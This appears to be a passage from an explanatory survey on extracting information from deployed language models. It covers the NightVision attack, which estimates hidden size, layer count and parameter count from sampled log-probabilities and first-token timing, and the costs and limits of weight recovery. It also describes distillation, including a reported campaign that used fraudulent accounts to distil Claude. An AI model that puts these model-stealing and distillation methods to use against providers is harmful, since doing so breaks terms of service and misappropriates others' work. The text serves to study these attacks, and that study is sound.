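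Zhang and colleagues could reliably tell four common number formats apart using 20 log-probabilities from one request. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. An attacker can learn from this how many digits of each logit there are to recover, but nothing about the values of the weights.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume an even narrower interface. They say that most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model picked and no longer offer a logit bias. (The OpenRouter endpoints that returned log-probabilities in 2025 generally returned several.) Their attack, NightVision, estimates a model's hidden size, number of layers and total parameter count.

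To find the hidden size, the attacker needs the log-probabilities of the same tokens after many different prompts. Without a logit bias, the attacker sees a token's log-probability only when the model picks that token. The attacker therefore uses prompts made of strange combinations of characters, which make many tokens plausible, and sets the temperature to 2 to make the output more random. They repeat each prompt up to a million times and keep the tokens that appeared after nearly all the prompts. Much as in the last-layer attack, the attacker then arranges the log-probabilities in a matrix and counts its independent directions.

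The number of layers comes from timing. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first token, and for long prompts most of that time goes into attention. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden size. The attacker finds α and β by timing open models whose sizes are public, then times the target and solves for L.

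A formula for a typical transformer then gives the number of parameters. For a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the count is roughly 13Ld² + 2Vd, where V is the vocabulary size. With 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gives about 8 billion. An error in d partly cancels out. If the attacker's estimate of d is 20% too low, the timing formula makes L 25% too high, so Ld² is 20% too low instead of the 36% it would be if L were correct.

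Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters:

| Quantity | Average relative error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 23% | All 32 |
| Hidden size | 9% | Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token |
| Layers and parameters, given the correct hidden size | about 53% | At least 3 billion parameters |
| Layers and parameters | often over 100% | Under 3 billion parameters |

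The estimated hidden size was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For some of the others, even the largest number of samples may have been too small to reveal all the independent directions, which would make the estimate too low. Using estimated hidden sizes throughout gave average errors on larger models of about 40% for hidden size, 25% for layers and 65% for parameters.

A typical attack needed about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the last-layer attack. At a dollar per million tokens, estimating three numbers would cost $400,000. The timing step needs only about 10 million tokens, but it requires an estimate of the hidden size and depends on the hardware and software that run the model. The Qwen 3.5 family needed a different value of β from the other models. Ellis and colleagues didn't test NightVision on commercial services, where the attacker would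 know less about the equipment.

An attacker who wants only the number of parameters may not need log-probabilities or timing. Ellis and colleagues describe another 2026 method, in which the attacker tests a model on obscure facts. Larger models can memorise more of these facts, so the attacker can estimate the model's size by comparing its score with those of open models.

These attacks support the assumption that an owner can't count on keeping the architecture secret. They don't bring an attacker much closer to the weights, because knowing a model's dimensions gives almost no information about the weights' values.

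### Whether anyone has recovered a whole production model

No published work up to early December 2026 is known to have recovered all the weights of a production language model from its outputs. The most advanced attacks on transformers have recovered at most one untrained block of about a million parameters, or small artificial models with several layers.

The number of queries is one obstacle. The most query-efficient attack on a complete block needed 0.26 queries per weight. At that rate, an attack on a model with 100 billion weights would take 26 billion queries. Each query would have to return a full vector of exact numbers, which ordinary customers don't receive.

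The amount of information in text doesn't rule out recovering the weights. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If 100 billion 16-bit weights were completely unpredictable, an attacker would need at least 96 billion output tokens to determine them, about five times the roughly 20 billion that NightVision's largest experiments sampled from one model. The greater obstacle is that nobody has a method for calculating the weights of many connected layers from the model's text, however much they collect. Nobody has proved that the text determines the weights either, even up to symmetries, since the known theorems about attention cover single layers and assume that the inputs can be any real vectors.

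### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The attacker sends the original model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains a different model to produce similar ones. If the answer to a prompt consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

where q is the probability that the new model gives to each token. The new model can have a different architecture and far fewer weights. It acquires some of the original's abilities, but its weights are its own, as with the copy that learned to read house numbers from 250 labels. Nothing in the process reveals the original's weights.

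Distillation is possible where weight recovery isn't. It needs only the model's text output, so withholding log-probabilities and logit biases doesn't prevent it. The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture and can use ordinary prompts about the tasks they care about.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says they did this to improve their own models, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate training method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

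Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion tokens, one twenty-fifth of what NightVision typically needs to estimate a model's dimensions. Someone who wants a capable model therefore gets much more from distillation than from any published attack on a production model's weights. A distilled model is less useful to someone who needs the original, for example to inspect its neurons or calculate its exact gradients.
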